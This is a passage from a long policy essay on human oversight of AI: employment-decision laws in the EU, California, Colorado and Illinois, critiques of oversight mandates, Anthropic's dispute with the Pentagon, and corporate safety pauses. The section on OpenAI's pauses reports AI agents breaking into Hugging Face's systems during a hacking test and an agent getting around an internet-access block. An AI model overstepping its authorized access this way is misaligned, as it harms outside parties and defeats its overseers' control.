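The law doesn't define "primarily", and another article in the National Law Review predicts litigation over its meaning. Courts could reasonably take the word to refer to the weight of the evidence, or to whether the decision would have happened without the system. Suppose the software picks out the ten lowest scorers among 500 packers, and a manager interviews all ten and dismisses five because of what they tell her. Under the first reading, she relied primarily on the interviews. Under the second, she relied primarily on the score, because she never considered dismissing the other 490.

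Employers have reason to prefer the first meaning, because one that convinces a court it relied on several factors avoids the duties to corroborate and notify. SB 947 makes this harder by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause has "deactivation" where one would expect "termination", so an employer might argue that the burden doesn't shift in a dismissal, but a court would probably treat this as a drafting slip.

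Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025. The text in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) contains several protections that are missing from the new law:

- Employers would have had to tell workers about a system at least 30 days before first using it, and to notify job applicants if a system would affect hiring.
- The bill covered independent contractors, including drivers whose app accounts a company might deactivate.
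- Customer ratings could not have been the only or main input for decisions about a worker.
- Workers could have requested a copy of their data from the past 12 months, instead of a description.

Proskauer's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For The Workplace* (2026) describes the vetoed bill as applying to virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. Its notice requirement was that broad, but its human review requirement also covered only discipline, dismissal and deactivation. The biggest loss in human review was therefore the coverage of contractors. Drivers and couriers are among the workers most exposed to dismissal by software, and the EU's directive protects them.

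For employees, the new law is stricter than SB 7 in some ways. SB 7 would have required a reviewer to look at the output and gather any other relevant information, which might have saved the packer. But it wouldn't have forbidden the employer to use an output the reviewer had found to be wrong, or shifted the burden of proof.

### Duties that apply even when a person decides

Colorado has taken almost the opposite approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers any system whose output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome. Consequential decisions include those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The law applies even if a person reviews every output. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) contrasts this with California's privacy regulations, whose duties on automated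 decisions do not apply if a capable reviewer weighs the output alongside other information and can change the result.

Colorado exempts tools that only summarize or organize information for a person. In the loan office, that would exempt the first step, where the AI extracts figures, but not the second, where it scores applicants. This test is easier to apply than "solely" or "primarily", because an inspector can see whether a system produces a score. But exempt tools can still influence decisions. A summary of the packer's record that omitted her training work could mislead a manager as much as a low score could.

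The law covers more systems than California's but requires less. The warehouse could let its software dismiss the packer without anyone looking at her case, but it would have to announce beforehand that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of the decision, it would have to explain the system's role and tell her how to exercise her rights. She could correct false personal data, such as wrong working hours, but not scores. She could also ask for "meaningful human review".

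That review has the most demanding definition in these laws. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, training, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and may not default to the output. A manager who did all this would probably discover why the packer scanned so few items.

But the employer must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A review for one packer takes little time. Suppose, though, that the company rejects 9,900 of 10,000 job applicants with an AI ranking, and 5 percent of them ask for a review. At 20 minutes each, the 495 reviews would take 165 hours. The company might call that unreasonable, and this excuse could become stronger as it automated more decisions. The law also gives employers little reason to have a person decide, because they owe the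 same notices either way.

### Keeping AI out of a role

A legislature can also reserve a task for a profession. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks, such as preparing notes. They need the client's written consent to record or transcribe a session for these supporting tasks. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions.

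The Illinois law lets AI draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but doesn't specify how carefully the therapist must read it. In such cases, it depends on an attentive reviewer as much as the other laws do. The law also exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a company may be able to avoid the ban by calling its chatbot a wellness coach. The ban could hurt people who can't find or afford a therapist, if an AI would have helped them.

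California has a similar law for health insurance. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, though insurers can still use software to help process claims.

If a state treated dismissals like therapy, the warehouse could use AI to record hours and schedule meetings but not to decide whether to dismiss a packer. Inspectors could find an illegal dismissal system more easily than a careless manager. The packer might still lose her job over her low count if a human manager looked at the same scan log and asked no questions.

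| Law | Can software alone dismiss the packer? | What the employer must do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, apart from narrow exceptions | Have a manager actually decide | 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Left to the GDPR | Appoint a trained overseer who can overrule the system | December 2027 |
| California, SB 947 | No | Corroborate the output and notify her, if it relied primarily on the system | July 2027 |
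| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Yes | Give notice, explain, and offer review where commercially reasonable | January 2027 |
| A ban modeled on Illinois's therapy law | No | Keep AI to administrative and supporting tasks | Hypothetical |

### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks most laws of this kind are based on a mistake. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made by machines alone, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

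He first argues that people can't do what the policies require. They accept bad advice and overrule good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix this. Discretion can also add unfairness. Research on bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges overrode a risk score's lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

Green's second charge is that the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable. A government can defend an unreliable algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a secret commercial risk score in sentencing, provided that the score didn't determine the sentence. Blame for errors can then fall on the official who approved the output instead of on the people who bought or built the system. The packer's manager would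 be in the same position as that official if her employer gave her 90 seconds per case.

The first charge is strong but too general. The pooled experiments described earlier suggest that people tend to improve on an AI when they are better at the task than it is. The packer's manager needs no statistical skill to learn about the training, because she can simply ask. A law requiring her to hear the packer before deciding would give her information that the software lacks, and compliance would be easier to check than with a duty to pay attention.

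The lawyers Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that besides catching errors, a person can justify a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the people affected with dignity. The packer may feel entitled to an answer from someone who understands what losing a job means, even if the answer is no. That is a good reason for a meeting with a manager who has real authority, but not for having an unseen employee click "approve".

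In a 2023 paper on "institutionalised distrust", Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated and proposes supervising them through measures such as limited terms of office, collective decisions and outside scrutiny. This answers the second charge better than the first, because it makes empty oversight easier to expose, but the people supervising the overseers may also be inattentive.

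Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works in practice. The public could then examine this evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The warehouse could run such a test by planting errors, as a hospital might for its radiologists. It could use old cases in which an inquiry would reveal an innocent explanation for the low score. If the managers approved most of those dismissals, their review would not be a safeguard. The Swedish breast screening trial shows that organizations can test a whole arrangement of people and AI before relying on it.

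Green wrote about governments, and his proposal is harder to apply to companies. Voters have a claim to approve how a welfare office makes decisions, but nobody would ask them to approve each warehouse's software. A regulator could require the test without the vote. Small employers would need help, because a company that dismisses three people a year has too few cases for a test. The software's supplier could run the test with managers from many companies, but its results might be biased toward its own product.

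### How competition reaches lawmakers

Legislators also worry about competitors outside their jurisdiction, and the pressure is clearest in Washington. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that described the US as in a race with adversaries for AI supremacy. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's 2024 law for criticism. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a federal lawsuit can make a state reconsider its law.

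Colorado's 2024 law, which required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, never took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The attorney general had confirmed that he wouldn't enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In May, the legislature replaced it with the narrower law on notices and review. That law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but xAI's lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

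The EU's delay has more than one cause. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 to make European companies more competitive by simplifying digital rules, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU separated the AI amendments from a larger package and hurried them through so that the new dates would apply before the old deadline of 2 August 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Companies that had prepared on time paid for their preparations earlier than they needed to, while those that had waited saved money, so companies may be more inclined to wait when the next deadline approaches.

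The same package would have weakened Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission proposed that the article no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, loosened its version in 2025. Companies there may now let software alone make most kinds of significant decisions, with safeguards such as a right to human intervention, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records.

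The narrowing of California's bill is weaker evidence of competition. In his veto message, quoted by the National Law Review, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He could have made this complaint about cost even if California had no rivals. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) describes how legislators then removed the advance notice. An early version of the new bill also banned systems that try to predict employees' behavior, but the final law prohibits only predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights. Each cut made the law weaker on paper, but SB 7 protected nobody once it was vetoed.

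### Enforcement so far

Of the laws in the table, only the GDPR has a record of enforcement on this point, and that record is small for a law that has applied since 2018. Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, 2.6 million euros in 2021 and another 5 million in 2024, partly over automated decisions about its riders. The second investigation began after a rider died in a crash while working and the company sent him an automatic message that it had closed his account. The second fine came to about 143 euros for each of the roughly 35,000 riders whose data the company had handled unlawfully.

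A Dutch court later ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros for failing to give drivers the explanations that the appeal court had required. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros for not properly explaining automated refusals of credit cards. Both penalties were for failing to explain decisions, which an authority can prove more easily than it can prove that a manager approved a dismissal without thinking.

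The high-risk rules in the AI Act and the new laws in California and Colorado don't yet apply, so they have no enforcement record. Illinois can fine violators of its therapy law up to $10,000, but the law is too new to tell whether the threat of fines deters violations.

California's 500-dollar penalty for employers looks low. If proper corroboration takes 100 dollars of a manager's time, skipping it saves money if fewer than one in five violations is penalized. Employers may worry more about other legal risks. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, and the National Law Review predicts that employees will try to sue under a separate state law that lets them enforce the labor code.

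In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the law. He must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two days a week. From January 2028, he must report each year how many cases he has brought and how many companies failed to correct a violation in time.

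## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

A company can limit its AI even where no law requires it to. Anthropic did this when it barred the US military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Two courts examined the dispute that followed, so it is unusually well documented. The immediate pressure on Anthropic came from a customer, but that customer could press hard because it had other suppliers.

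### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. The usage policy allowed activities including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always contained the two prohibitions. The Pentagon didn't treat them as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

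That fall, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and cut it off from the department's partners. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic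 to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic received formal notices of its designation, under two statutes, on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying that they were "very close here".

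### A supplier's refusal and an elected government's authority

Anthropic had different reasons for its two prohibitions. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This reason would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough. His practical worry about surveillance was that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But his main objection was that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that problem worse.

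Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, a company that declines to sell its product for one purpose hasn't decided anything for the military, which can still buy elsewhere. The company may also know better than its customer where the product fails.

The government responds that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a use, but neither can remove Anthropic's executives. Also, if a military operation depends on software from five suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, its commanders have to follow five private policies as well as the law. A misunderstanding about any of them could stop the operation halfway.

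This argument is strongest against a supplier that decides case by case. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. They may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have made Anthropic the judge of particular military actions, a role that a fixed prohibition does not give the company.

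The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

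Democratic authority is a weaker reason for punishing a refusal. A government can have the right to decide how its army fights without having the right to make every company sell to it on the government's terms. Congress has given presidents some power to compel suppliers through the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth threatened to use that power and then didn't. "Lawful" is also a weak limit if Amodei is right that the law hasn't caught up with AI. The department's lawyers would decide what was lawful until a court or Congress corrected them.

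### Two courts, two statutes

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but found that it had punished the company for criticizing the government, which violated the First Amendment. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary.

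Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. But the company can't see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose inner workings people can't inspect. Lin also thought it implausible that officials feared sabotage while they were still negotiating a contract. According to Mondaq, Anthropic lost outright only on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

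The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September, it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

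Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute they applied covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. They held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive, though they had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. They also rejected the claim of retaliation because, in their view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

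Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming "a national security threat". She thought Congress meant to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

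| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the statute covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans fall | The second designation stands |

Together, the rulings leave other federal agencies free to use Claude. But the Pentagon can keep it out of its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

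The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the statutes differ. Their accounts of the facts are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's limit on the military was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it, but Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce such limits through training. Both could be partly right, because Anthropic can't alter a model the military already has but could train the next one differently.

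The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which would reveal a model that often refused orders but could miss rare refusals. If a model wrongly refused one military request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests would have only about a 10 percent chance of exposing the fault. This risk is real, but it applies to Anthropic's rivals too. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic differed from its rivals because it had announced in advance which uses it would refuse.

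The ruling discourages suppliers from making their limits effective, because a supplier that trains a limit into its model runs a greater risk of exclusion than one that only writes the limit into a contract. Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its contract, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude. A refusal trained into the model works without monitoring, but the majority called that manipulation.

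On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts deny most such requests.

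### Whether the limit changed anything but the supplier

If a rival does the refused work on the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic will have kept its own model out of two uses without preventing either. Hegseth's January order makes that outcome more likely because it requires the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. When a supplier accepts the clause without adding terms, the two uses are restricted only by the law and the [military's own rules on human control of weapons].

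OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a staff memo published by The Information, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his account alone doesn't establish what the safety layer does. It would achieve what Anthropic wanted only if it stopped the Pentagon from doing something the department considered lawful. But then the Pentagon would have accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had refused from Anthropic.

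A single refusal is unlikely to prevent a use when there are several capable suppliers. If five suppliers each independently have an 80 percent chance of refusing, all five will refuse only 33 percent of the time, so the Pentagon will find a willing supplier in two cases out of three. A refusal matters more when the supplier's product is much better than the alternatives. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the military kept using it in the Iran war after talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Replacing Claude therefore seems to have been inconvenient, but the Pentagon was prepared to do it.

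There is also little evidence that the two prohibitions had stopped any military operation before the dispute. Amodei said in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Since then, the Pentagon has expanded its account of what it lost. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because it forbade battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState reports that Anthropic permitted weapons development, and Lin found that the company had agreed to drop all but a few restrictions and in the end refused to drop only two.

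The refusal was expensive but did not ruin Anthropic. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has confirmed the figure. Still, Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised 81.3 billion dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most a quarter of one percent of that. A small firm that earned most of its income from the military could not have survived taking the same position.

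The government's punishment was a larger threat to Anthropic than losing sales to rivals, the usual objection to unilateral limits. If Hegseth's original order had stood, every military contractor would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defense. A company that expects such treatment stands to lose more than the contract, so it has more reason to give in. Lin's ruling removed the broadest part of the threat, so it protects companies that want to refuse a use, though it can't ensure that their refusal prevents that use.

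### Promises to pause, and actual pauses

Anthropic loosened another of its limits during the same dispute. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for developing its models, took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

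A promise to pause only while holding a significant lead can't slow a close race. Suppose two companies both make this promise, and each counts six months as a significant lead. If they are three months apart, neither has to pause, however poor their safeguards are. If one is nine months ahead, it has to pause for at most three months, because after that its lead is no longer significant. The condition makes sense for a company that thinks its pause would merely let a less careful rival take over.

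A pause would do Anthropic far more harm than refusing two military uses. The refusal put its business with one customer and that customer's contractors at risk, but a pause would hold back every future product while rivals kept working. No outside party could enforce the old promise to pause, either. The Pentagon would have noticed at once if Anthropic had changed its contract terms, but a company that decides for itself whether its safeguards are "adequate" can avoid a pause by lowering the standard.

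OpenAI paused some of its training twice, in August and September 2026, although its rivals had not agreed to do the same. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, a group of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to deploy. That pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

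The September pause was broader. After an agent in training got around a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would stop all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It set no end date but said it would resume once confident in additional safeguards. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

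These pauses followed incidents, whereas Anthropic's old promise was meant to prevent them. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter private. By the time of the September pause, a US senator had opened an inquiry. OpenAI had a selfish reason to pause, because continuing as before would have risked another incident and the blame for it.

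It is hard to say how much the publicity mattered. The September incident did less visible damage than the attack on Hugging Face but led to the wider pause, which suggests that OpenAI was reacting to a pattern, the attention it was getting, or both. The August pause was too short for a rival to gain much from it. A company willing to stop for two weeks after an accident might still refuse to stop for a year to prevent one. No outside body had ordered the pauses, so OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

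### Who inside a company can say no

A limit that a company sets for itself also depends on whether anyone inside has the authority to enforce it. Frimpong (2026) studied this at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*. He uses the term "ethics suppression" for cases in which a company keeps its ethics reviewers but they have little influence on what it does. This differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts principles mainly to improve its image. Reviewers could lose influence even if the managers who hired them were sincere.

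Frimpong used company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work to examine four companies' formal ethics structures, the authority those structures had over decisions, the pressure to compete, the ability of staff to raise concerns, and the outcome in each case. He concludes that all four had visible ethics structures, but that these were often only advisory and had too little authority to change major decisions. Shorter development cycles left less time for review. At Google, responsibility was spread over so many departments that disputes were hard to resolve.

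The pattern is plausible, but the study can't show that competition caused it. Frimpong chose companies that were under strong competitive pressure and had known controversies, so he had no company with less pressure or controversy to compare them with. He found less visible conflict at Microsoft, yet still treats the company as an example of the risk. Some of the evidence also fits the explanation poorly. His main example at Google, the dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, came before the release of ChatGPT set off the rush to deploy chatbots.

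Frimpong acknowledges that he coded the documents alone, used only public sources and interviewed nobody. Relying on public sources is a particular problem for this question because newspapers report when a company dismisses a critic but seldom learn when an ethics team quietly delays a release. A stronger study would count how often reviewers asked for a delay and how often they got one, before and after a major rival released a product. The journal accepted the paper in July 2026, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's pauses. Those pauses show that a company under intense competition can still stop work for safety reasons, but not whether its safety staff could have forced it to.

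### Attempts to hold back together

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps to get around the weakness of unilateral limits: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate the speed of development, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies should pace development and promised to match that commitment.

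The first step, admitting evaluators, is the easiest because a company can do it without slowing down. It could also make the second step, mutual pacing, possible, since that depends on rivals noticing quickly when one of them speeds up. But a company that keeps the evaluators' findings secret gives its rivals no reason to slow down.

Companies find it harder to coordinate how fast they develop AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns. Amodei's plan would not work for long if a company as large as Meta stayed out. Competitors who agree to limit their output may also violate antitrust law, so the companies would probably need the government's permission.

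Employees have been more willing than their companies to support a rival's limit. According to the Clearinghouse's record of the case, OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit in March. Their support didn't change the ruling, but a company that depends on scarce researchers has reason to care what those researchers think.

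On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

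The accord requires little of a company, which may explain why companies with such different views signed it. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but a company whose rules allow it to hand every decision to AI could pass the audit. The accord also didn't end the dispute over Claude. Less than two months after Anthropic signed, the government was still asking the appeals court to leave the company's designation in place.

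## Other fields that kept or lost the human decision-maker

Chess players, stock traders, airlines and armies had to decide how much to leave to machines before general-purpose AI existed. People still choose every move at the chessboard, and airliners still carry two pilots. But computers now carry out most stock trades, and some drones finish their attacks without human control. Much of the difference comes from who sets the rule that keeps a person in charge, whether others can see when someone breaks it, how much a violator gains, and whether the person still contributes anything.

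### Chess with and without computers

An ordinary phone can now run a chess program that beats the world champion. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) therefore forbids players to bring a phone or any other unapproved device into the playing area, and a player who does so normally loses the game. FIDE can enforce this because it controls the ratings, the titles and the world championship, and players have no other federation of similar standing to join.

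Chess organizers search players with metal detectors and often delay the online broadcast so that an accomplice can't send moves in time. In 2019, someone photographed the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament in Strasbourg. FIDE took away his title and banned him for six years.

Investigators also compare a player's moves with a computer's. Suppose a player of a certain strength normally picks the computer's first choice in 55 percent of positions. Over 270 positions in nine games, she would match it about 149 times, and luck would seldom take her above 165. If she matched it 203 times, or 75 percent, she would almost certainly be cheating. But if she looked at a computer only once per game, at the hardest moment, she would gain about four matches, too few to distinguish from luck. One good hint per game could still win her the tournament, so organizers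 have to keep searching players.

Audience demand also supports the ban. In the last game of the 2024 world championship, Ding Liren lost his title to Gukesh Dommaraju by blundering in a position he could have drawn. A computer would have seen the mistake at once, but spectators were watching to see whether a tired person would make it. Tournaments between computer programs have much stronger play but attract far fewer viewers. If viewers suspected players had secret help, the event would lose its appeal, so organizers, sponsors and honest players have a financial reason to support the ban.

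In correspondence chess, players have days to choose a move, and the international federation lets them use computers. A reader of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* asked why the federation doesn't ban them. It probably allows them because nobody could enforce a ban on people who play from home for two years.

Correspondence players used to win by wide margins. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. The player who wrote the article had a big victory of his own as late as 1996. Since then, draws have become the usual result. According to the American correspondence league CCLA, 75.0 percent of games in the 25th world championship final were drawn, and 93.4 percent in the 30th.

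The draw rate then fell to 87.5 percent in the 32nd final because of one player's losses. *32nd ICCF WC Statistics*, a forum post, reports that 119 of the 136 games were draws and that Steffen Bock lost 13 of the other 17. Without his games, 116 of 120 were draws, or about 97 percent. Players at the board also draw more than they once did, because they make fewer mistakes. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that under 25 percent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches had a winner.

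Jon Edwards won the 32nd final on a tie-break, with two wins and 14 draws. In American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he says that computers are still weak at long-term planning in some positions, and that his best ideas were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He knows how he worked, but if human planning often decided games, more than four of those 120 games would have had a winner. A rival's computer can probably defend against most good plans. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a 2023 forum discussion of the next final, Uri Blass said he would not be surprised if only one game had a winner, because a player miscopied the computer's move.

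Correspondence chess shows what can happen when people keep their role after the temporary human-AI partnership described in Schneier's IVY essay ends. Players are still formally in charge, since they choose and send every move, but the result hardly depends on them. According to a participant in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, the federation has also experimented with preset openings. These may produce more wins, but they don't give players a larger part in winning.

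### Securities trading

In the stock market, competition over speed took people out of individual trades. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies, so their prices should move together. Over intervals of a thousandth of a second they don't, and a firm that sees one rise in price can buy the other before it catches up.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured how long these price gaps lasted. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, according to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a simple signal, so people were already too slow in 2005. The profit from each gap stayed the same, which suggests that faster equipment changed who won the race to trade on a gap but not how much the winner made. *Quantifying the High-Frequency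 Trading Arms Race*, a later study of London trading by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, found that races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

The races exist because exchanges handle orders one at a time. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for $100.00, and then news makes it worth $100.05. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer while ten other firms try to accept it. If all eleven are equally fast, the dealer loses the race ten times out of eleven and has to charge ordinary investors more to cover the losses.

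Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges hold auctions at short intervals, for example every tenth of a second, and handle together all the orders that arrived in each interval. The dealer would usually have time to withdraw the offer. If not, the ten firms would bid the price up to 100.05, and the dealer would lose nothing. The auctions would make tiny differences in speed worthless, but they wouldn't return trading decisions to people, since nobody can weigh a trade in a tenth of a second.

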